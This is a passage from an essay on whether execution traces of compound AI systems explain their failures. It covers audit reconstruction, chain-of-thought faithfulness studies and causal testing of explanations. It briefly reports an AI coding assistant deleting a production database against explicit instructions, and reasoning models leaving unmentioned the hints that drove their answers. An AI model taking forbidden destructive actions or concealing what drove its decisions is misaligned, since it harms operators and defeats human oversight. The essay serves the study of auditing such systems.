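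In one experiment they cite, Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues took false claims from models' own reasoning and presented the same words as coming from a user, a tool or a memory store. The models then explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. Someone reading the original transcripts might have mistakenly concluded that the models lacked the knowledge to spot the errors, when whether they corrected them depended in large part on where the words seemed to come from.

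The standard seems right for anything a model decides, but it is stricter than necessary for ordinary code. The shop's program always copies the retriever's passages into the prompt, so nobody needs a replay to show that the expired policy reached the model. A replay is worth running to test whether the answer depended on that policy.

### Reconstructing a decision for an auditor

In July 2025, Replit's AI coding assistant deleted an entire production database despite explicit instructions not to. An investigator of such an incident knows what the assistant did but still has to find out who authorised it to act, which rules applied and how it reached the decision. Most of these are questions about what happened, but answering them requires different trace fields from those that help with debugging.

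Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, published a pilot study in May 2026 that tested whether common trace formats contain the answers. Solozobov took one example trace in each of six formats: Amazon Bedrock Agents, LangSmith, Anthropic's tool use, OpenAI's agent tools, OpenTelemetry as exported by Google's Vertex, and MCP. A program then classified how well an investigator could recover seven properties of a decision from each:

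| Property | Fully recoverable | Partly | Missing | Not open to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action taken | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inputs | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Who was operating the agent | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Limits of its authority | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| State afterwards | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Policy behind the decision | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Model's reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

With half credit for partial recovery, the Bedrock and OpenAI examples scored 85.7%, LangSmith and Anthropic 71.4%, and OpenTelemetry and MCP 42.9%. Solozobov also reconstructed the Replit incident from public reports and could recover the action and the operator, but not the policy or the limits of the assistant's authority.

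These scores don't rank the vendors, because the traces were short, hand-written examples that came with Solozobov's own software, and no second person checked the categories. The Bedrock example scored well on policy because its writer included a step that names "refund-policy-v3". Without it, the policy would have counted as missing. The result for reasoning also follows partly from the definitions, which assume that outsiders can't inspect a model's deliberation. The pilot is better evidence that a system can produce plenty of trace data and still omit the rule behind a decision.

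TinyFish, an AI-agent company, finds a similar gap in OpenTelemetry's conventions, which have no field for whether a person approved a tool call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing evidence through an agent's run, adds that ordinary spans don't fully capture the claims an agent generates, its memories or its reasons for calling a tool. A company can add many of these fields, but an auditor could then know who approved a refund and still not know why the model proposed it.

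### Is a successful repair enough?

Many engineers would reply that a record explains a failure well enough if it helps them fix it. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik took a similar view in 2002, when he asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) summarise his position as the view that people understand a system when they can repair a broken one.

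Traces can guide repairs even with no human involved. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent attempt 89 command-line tasks. A second agent read the traces and reported why each attempt had succeeded or failed. A third then edited the harness, which is everything around the model, such as its prompt, tools and memory. All three used GPT-5.4. Over ten rounds and about 32 hours, the success rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0%.

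That gain amounts to six or seven tasks, and Lin and colleagues measured it on the same tasks they had used to improve the harness. The new harness also improved other models' results on those tasks by 5 to 10 percentage points. But on a separate set of 500 software bugs, it raised GPT-5.4's success rate only from 75.2% to 75.6%. Some of the repairs may therefore have suited the original tasks better than coding in general.

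But a repair can work without revealing the cause, as the replay experiments showed. Switching to the larger model might fix the laptop answer but leave the expired policy in the index. This may not matter for one urgent complaint, but it does if the shop wants to know what else could go wrong.

### What happens inside the model

Traces stop at the model's boundary, which is the strongest reason to think that they only record behaviour. The span for the second model call contains both policies in its input and the word "no" in its output, but nothing about how the model got from one to the other. As Anthropic's incident reports show, the span may not even identify the kind of server that produced the answer.

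Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a trace can store this text, known as a chain of thought. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether this text explains a model's answer by adding hints to questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured answer B. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the reasoning models that relied on the hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

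Those models are old, but more recent work also gives reasons for caution. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step of a model's written reasoning changed the chance of reaching the original answer. To do this, they restarted the model 50 times from each point in the text, much as Shen and colleagues did with agents.

In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake and should check. The two sentences looked almost equally important in the text, but the first check changed nothing, while the second uncovered a sign error and raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

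Only about 2% of the steps in the main test mattered. Du and colleagues asked language models to find these steps from the text alone, and the best judge scored between a ninth and a sixth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Judges trained for the task reached about half of that maximum on wrong answers, but only 10% to 20% on right ones. The reasoning came from small models, mostly working on mathematics, so the results may not carry over to the largest current models.

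Like Shen and colleagues' measure, this one does not detect anything that happens the same way every time, so a necessary sum can score zero.

Other studies suggest something similar. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that once a model has settled on an answer, the reasoning it writes afterwards has little effect. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) warns that if correct answers often come with invalid reasoning, the reasoning text isn't straightforward evidence of how the model reached those answers.

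However, Du and colleagues cite 2025 work that found written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. Their own results fit this, since answers to the hardest problems almost always contained at least one step that mattered, while answers to easier ones did so less often. When they added a hint to questions about whether someone had behaved badly, the share of answers with such a step fell from 58% to 15%, because the hint had mostly settled the answer before the model wrote anything.

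Comparing 20 days with 14 is easy, so the model's written reasoning about the laptop would be fairly weak evidence of how it reached its answer. The shop could learn more by changing the input. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) tests models with pairs of documents that require different answers. Similarly, the engineer could change the limit in the old policy from 14 days to 25 and see whether the answer becomes yes. This would show whether the answer depends on the limit, though not how the model uses it.

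### Causes shared between requests

A trace groups spans by request, so it is poorly suited to finding causes that several requests share. Suppose the shop caches answers to common questions, including the wrong answer about laptops. The next 300 customers who ask get the same answer within milliseconds. Their traces contain a successful cache lookup but no search, no model call and no expired policy. An engineer who reads them one by one sees 300 failures with no visible cause, although they all come from the single failure that produced the cached answer.

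The shop could fix this by storing the original trace ID with each cached answer and linking to that trace whenever the cache returns the answer. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* proposes logging which pieces of text a system reused, which it discarded and under what rule. The problem therefore lies in how traces group events, and better records can solve much of it.

Shared causes also distort experiments. If the shop randomly assigns customers to two models but both groups share a cache, some customers in each group get answers that the other model generated. Suppose the true difference in failure rates is 10 percentage points, and 30% of each group's answers come from the same mixed cache. The measured difference would be 7 points, so each group needs its own cache.

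Memory and saved files can carry a mistake forward in the same way. ChainSWE, a benchmark that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, has coding agents fix several bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each one started from a correct copy of the code, but only 36.5% when they inherited the code left by their earlier attempts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp attribute 48% of the later failures to this inherited state. If each fix had its own trace, the trace of a failed fix might look like a poor attempt at an easy bug.

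Feedback from users can create a slower loop. Suppose the shop trains its router on customers' ratings. Customers who don't know the returns policy may give five stars to polite but wrong answers from the small model, and the router could then learn to send it more returns questions. Each trace would correctly record the router's choice and its difficulty score. To find the cause, the engineer would need the router's training history, which isn't part of any single request.

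### The microprocessor experiment

Better records may not solve all these problems. Jonas and Kording tested a similar hope in neuroscience, where many researchers expected that more data would reveal how brains work. They studied the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understand completely and that was used in early Apple, Commodore and Atari machines. A simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire while the chip started Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then analysed this data with standard neuroscience methods.

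"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes a test that disabled a simulated chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the others stopped only one game, because each performs a small part of a general operation, such as addition, that the game happens to need. This result could be misread as showing that a transistor is specific to one game, such as Donkey Kong.

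Other methods found patterns that were real but unhelpful. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Another method looked for causes by testing whether one signal helped predict another, and it found some true connections between parts of the chip but missed others. None of the methods revealed that the chip repeatedly fetches, decodes and executes instructions, as electrical engineering students learn.

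An engineer with complete traces could make the same kind of mistake by concluding that the retriever is a "returns component" because removing it breaks only the answers about returns. The retriever searches every document, and the small model may have memorised enough to answer the other questions without it.

The comparison has limits, some of which Jonas and Kording acknowledge. They observed only three games and only while they were starting, and they suggest that a task that isolated one operation would have made the results of disabling transistors more meaningful. Other writers have raised further objections:

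- **The data lacked a useful level of description.** A blog post, *Brains and Car Engines, revisited* (2017), argues that what neuroscience most needs is the inputs and outputs of each region. A good trace has exactly this for each component, and the shop's engineers also know what each component is for, because they built the system.
- **Disabling one part at a time is a poor method.** Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied a small network that played Space Invaders. Removing one of its neurons barely affected the score, yet removing only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than removing any other connection. When they removed many combinations of neurons and calculated Shapley values, the same neuron came out as the most important.
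- **A chip is the wrong test case.** Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, prefers trained networks, which resemble brains more closely. Nobody knows in advance how they work, so researchers can't steer their methods towards an answer they already have.

The first objection matters most for compound systems. The shop is in a much better position than a neuroscientist to study what happens between components, but a worse one to study what happens inside the model, because a customer of a commercial model usually can't record any of its internal activity. Fakhar and Hilgetag's result supports replacing components in combination, but a Shapley value only ranks the parts. They had to study their important neuron's connections separately to find out what it did.

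### A test for explanations of the whole system

Lindsay proposes that an understanding of a network should be accepted once further experiments have confirmed it. A similar test would suit compound systems, where an explanation of overall behaviour should predict the effect of a change that nobody has made yet. Fitting the failures already on record is too easy a test, because several explanations can usually do that.

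In the earlier case, 40 requests a day receive an expired document and 20 of them fail. One engineer thinks the expired documents cause the failures. Another thinks that questions about returns are hard and that the system also happens to retrieve old documents for them. Both explanations fit every trace, but if the shop removed the expired documents, the first engineer would expect the failure rate for these requests to fall from 50% to almost zero, and the second would expect it to stay the same.

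The shop could test them as follows:

1. Before the change, write down how large the effect should be, which requests it should affect and what should stay the same.
2. Remove the expired documents for a random half of requests. Run the old search for the other half as usual, and also run it in the background for the first half to identify the requests that would have received an expired document.
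3. Compare the result with both predictions.

After ten days, each half would contain about 200 of these requests. If about 100 fail in the unchanged half and almost none in the changed half, the first engineer is right. If 60 still fail in the changed half, both are partly right. The total number of failures would be a poor guide, because removing the documents for everyone would reduce it only from 500 a day to 480, and a total that size typically varies by about 22 by chance.

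Lin and colleagues have already tested predictions of this kind. Each time their system edited the harness, it had to name the tasks that the edit would fix and the tasks that it might break. The next round showed how often it was right:

| Prediction | Predictions that came true | Actual changes it had predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the edit would fix | 33.7% (6.5% by chance) | 51.4% (10.6% by chance) |
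| Tasks the edit would break | 11.8% (5.6% by chance) | 11.1% (5.4% by chance) |

The system had therefore learned something from the traces about why tasks failed, but very little about what kept the other tasks working, even though it had traces of those successes too. Some tasks probably also changed from success to failure by luck, which no explanation could have predicted.

Lin and colleagues also tested four parts of the new harness separately, and adding up the separate effects explains the total gain better than they suggest. They add the gains from memory, tools and middleware (code that runs between the model and its tools), get 11.1 points, and contrast this with the 7.3 points that the whole harness gained. But the fourth part, the new prompt, lowered the score by 2.3 points on its own. Including it brings the sum to 8.8 points, which differs from the actual gain by little more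 than one task out of 89. They ran these tests after finishing the harness, so the sum was not a prediction, although the same calculation could have been used to make one.

A prediction can also succeed because the new change resembles old ones. If the shop has reworded its prompt ten times and the failure rate has hardly moved, anyone can predict the result of the eleventh rewording without knowing how the system works. Predicting the effect of removing a component, or of changing two at once, would be a harder test.
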